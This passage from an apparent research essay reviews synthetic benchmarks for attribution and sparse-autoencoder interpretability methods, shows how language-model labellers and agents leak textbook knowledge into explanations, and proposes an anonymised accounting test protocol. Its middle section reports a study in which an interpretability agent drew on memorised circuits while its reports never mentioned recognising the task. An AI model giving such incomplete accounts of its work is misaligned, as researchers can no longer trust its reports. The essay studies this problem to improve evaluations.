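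Synthetic tests also differ in how they rank methods. In the *Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework*, the gradient method was nearly perfect on tables, while RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes, was best on time series. On images, LIME came last on one score and first on the other two.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured how closely different quality scores agree when ranking SAEs. The average rank correlation was 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs but only 0.08 for variants of one design, the comparison researchers usually need. Synthetic and natural checks gave consistent results for one score, which tests whether removing features can correct a bias. When the test removed many features, the score was negatively correlated with true quality on synthetic data, and on a real language model it got worse as the SAEs trained.

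Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench results carry over to real models because the benchmark reproduces patterns already seen in those models. That match is encouraging, but correctly predicting a new ranking would be stronger evidence.

Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, and points out that many such methods calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, treat missing inputs the same way and use the same baseline before concluding that they really disagree. Test results need similar care because tests can also measure different things. For example, Katakam's synthetic tasks score explanations of single predictions, while the real-data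 test scores an average over all of them.

None of these studies ranks the same methods by the same score across built-in mechanisms, trained-in rules and natural models. Until someone does, the safest choice is a test whose inputs are about as correlated with one another as those in the intended application.

### How textbook knowledge leaks into explanations

Attribution methods such as SHAP produce only numbers, so their output can't repeat what a textbook says. But SAE features have no labels, and researchers often use language models to write them. Suppose the 20 firms that most strongly activate a feature all have large inventories, high receivables, little cash and a financial year that ends in January. A language model asked to label the feature has to choose among these properties. Its training data includes the finding that rising inventories often precede lower earnings, so it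 is likely to choose "inventory build-up". A researcher who compares that label with the textbook will then record a match, even if the feature actually tracks receivables.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this kind of leak in tools that describe a model's internal states in words. In these tools, one language model (the describer) receives the internal states of another (the target) and answers questions about them. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, a describer trained for this task was right 64% of the time. The same language model without that training did equally well when given only the target's input text.

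The researchers then trained target models on facts about invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the describer identified their countries 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled between people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the describer's answers matched the stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the target had been trained on. With fictional countries and foods it scored zero, although the target had learned them. The zero alone could mean that the facts were absent from the states the describer received, but its bias toward stereotypes strongly suggests that it was answering from its own knowledge.

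A similar leak can occur when a language model runs the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that experimented on the components of six published circuits and explained what each component does. Its explanations seemed competitive with those of human researchers. But when the team asked Claude about the indirect object identification circuit without having it run any experiments, it listed attention heads by layer and number, with their functions. GPT-5, which judged whether the explanations matched, had also memorized the circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

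This was not apparent from the agent's reports. It never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms and they still contained mistakes. To test how much it relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly permuted ones. Accuracy barely changed until more than 70% of the results were permuted, then fell substantially, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's success. Below 70%, however, the agent may have either recovered the real pattern or filled the gaps from memory.

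Published explanations may contain errors, so an agent that contradicts one may be right. In one circuit, a head described as attending to the previous word gave that word the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Using less familiar tasks reduces the risk that answers come from memory. For their four tasks, Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose two that researchers had studied extensively and two that they had not. But informed guessing is still possible on unfamiliar tasks, and in accounting a sensible guess is often the textbook answer. Random rules, like those Zhong and colleagues planted, prevent such guessing.

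### A proposed protocol for an accounting test

The following protocol is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. It keeps real accounts and real outcomes but replaces the textbook list with measurements of each trained model.

1. Fix the success criteria in advance. The researcher records which changes to a ratio count, how large an effect must be before the model "uses" a ratio, and what score a method needs. This prevents anyone from adjusting the criteria to suit a favoured method. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue more generally that interpretability claims need clear conditions under which they would be false. The cost is that a badly chosen threshold can spoil the study, and anything unexpected needs confirmation on new data.

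2. Train several equally accurate models on the same firms, with at least one that departs from the textbook. To make a model ignore inventory, the researcher can shuffle the inventory column between firms during training, so that the model learns to rely on receivables instead. All models whose AUCs on later years fall within one percentage point of each other enter the test. An explainer that ignores the model, including one that studies only the original training data, must give the same report for all of them. If four models rely on four different ratios, it can be fully right about only one. The cost is more training, and the trick works only for ratios with close substitutes. The researcher should also vary the training method, given how much it affected results in the model-organism study.

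3. Anonymise the firms and the ratios. Codes replace the names and dates of firms, the ratios become x1 to x40, and the researcher rescales each one. This makes it harder for a language model to recall a firm's results or to recognise a textbook ratio by name. It also puts methods that describe concepts in plain words at a disadvantage, because their labels have to take a form such as "x7 is high relative to x3". Some leakage may remain, since arithmetic links between columns can reveal which ratio is which.

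4. Measure each model's reliance on every ratio before running any interpretability method. With 40 ratios, 2,000 firms and 20 replacement values per ratio, this takes 1.6 million forecasts, which is quick for a small network. The test then no longer depends on premise 2, because the answer key describes what each model uses. The difficult part is choosing the changes. The researcher should measure both the effect of changing one ratio alone and the effect of edits that respect accounting identities, and report both if they disagree. Methods that make similar changes themselves, such as permutation importance, will have an advantage.

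5. Run explainers with no access to the models as null baselines. One can be a language model that knows the real names of the ratios, and another a procedure that correlates the training data with outcomes. A third can receive the method's genuine output for the wrong model, which keeps the format but removes the relevant information. A method gets credit only for its lead over the best of these. The lead can be much smaller than the raw score. When Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt models' predictions from SHAP explanations, they reached an R² of 0.823, but a control that used averages of the predictions and no explanation reached 0.781. The cost is the effort of building good baselines, since a weak one makes every method look better.

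6. Score false reports as well as recovery. If a model uses 4 of the 40 ratios, a method that names all 40 finds every correct one, but only 10% of its answers are right, and its F1 score is 0.18. A method that names five ratios, three of them correctly, scores 0.67. The researcher should score the direction of each effect separately. This step penalises methods that name everything or always give the same long textbook list. The cost is that a ratio with a small effect may fall on either side of the threshold, so the results should include several thresholds, all chosen in step 1.

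A reasonable criterion for success would be an average F1 at least 0.2 above the best baseline, and a higher F1 than that baseline on every off-textbook model. The second condition is needed because a method could get a good average from the models that follow the textbook. A researcher who can't run the whole protocol should keep the off-textbook models, the measurements of reliance and the baselines with no access to the model. Without them, a high score could still come from knowledge of accounting alone.
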